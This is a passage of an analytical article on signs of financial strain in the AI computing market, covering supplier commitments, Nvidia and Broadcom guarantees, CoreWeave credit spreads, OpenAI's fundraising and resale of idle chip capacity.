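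When a buyer gets into trouble, installed compute is slow to change because suppliers have already made the chips or bought the parts. Contracts, guarantees and borrowing costs change sooner.

Renegotiated commitments are the first thing to look for. Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, a blog post that is pessimistic about the whole industry, points out that Nvidia cut its commitments to smaller AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, from $36 billion to $32 billion in the October quarter. Observer confirms the $32 billion and adds that it depends on those companies finding finance and getting their equipment running. In the same quarter, though, Nvidia's commitments to lease data centres and cloud services for itself rose from $74 billion to $102 billion, which suggests it does not expect a glut. SpaceX is more exposed to a renegotiation. Once it has delivered all the capacity,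 Anthropic and Google would pay it about $48 billion a year, about a sixth of what it plans to invest in 2027, and both can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

A payment under one of the guarantees would be a much stronger signal, since a guarantor pays only when a tenant or borrower has not. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion. Up to $105 billion of that is for one Ohio campus where OpenAI plans to lease space, and that guarantee takes effect building by building. Nvidia had paid nothing by 25 October. Broadcom's accounts will show whether it has paid anything on the guarantees behind Anthropic's chips. If Anthropic began paying its chip rent with its convertible notes, that would be a milder warning, because it has enough cash to pay the rent and avoid the interest.

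Credit spreads, the extra interest that a borrower pays over government debt, are a daily measure of how worried lenders are. Waters puts the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds at about 18 per cent, about 13 percentage points above ten-year US Treasury bonds. Yet banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for the same company against a contract with Meta. Lenders have turned away from the weakest borrowers but still trust those borrowers' customers. Wider spreads on debt that depends on Meta, Google or Broadcom would threaten the growth rate. OpenAI has to raise much of its money from private investors, so its funding rounds are a rough substitute for spreads. World Journal relays a Financial Times report that the company had trouble with its latest round even after cutting the target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

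Idle capacity is the hardest sign to measure. At a trading event for chip contracts, 59 per cent of participants were sellers and 23 per cent buyers, according to NOWnews, but sellers have the most reason to attend. World Journal reports that a well-known AI start-up was reselling computing time it did not need, despite monthly revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. It also cites TechCrunch's view that chips may be poorly distributed rather than oversupplied, since the main price indexes had stayed fairly stable. Those indexes draw mostly on data from neoclouds, and hyperscalers do not publish how many of their chips are idle. The first public sign of a serious surplus might therefore be Anthropic or OpenAI subletting chips that it must pay for under a take-or-pay commitment.
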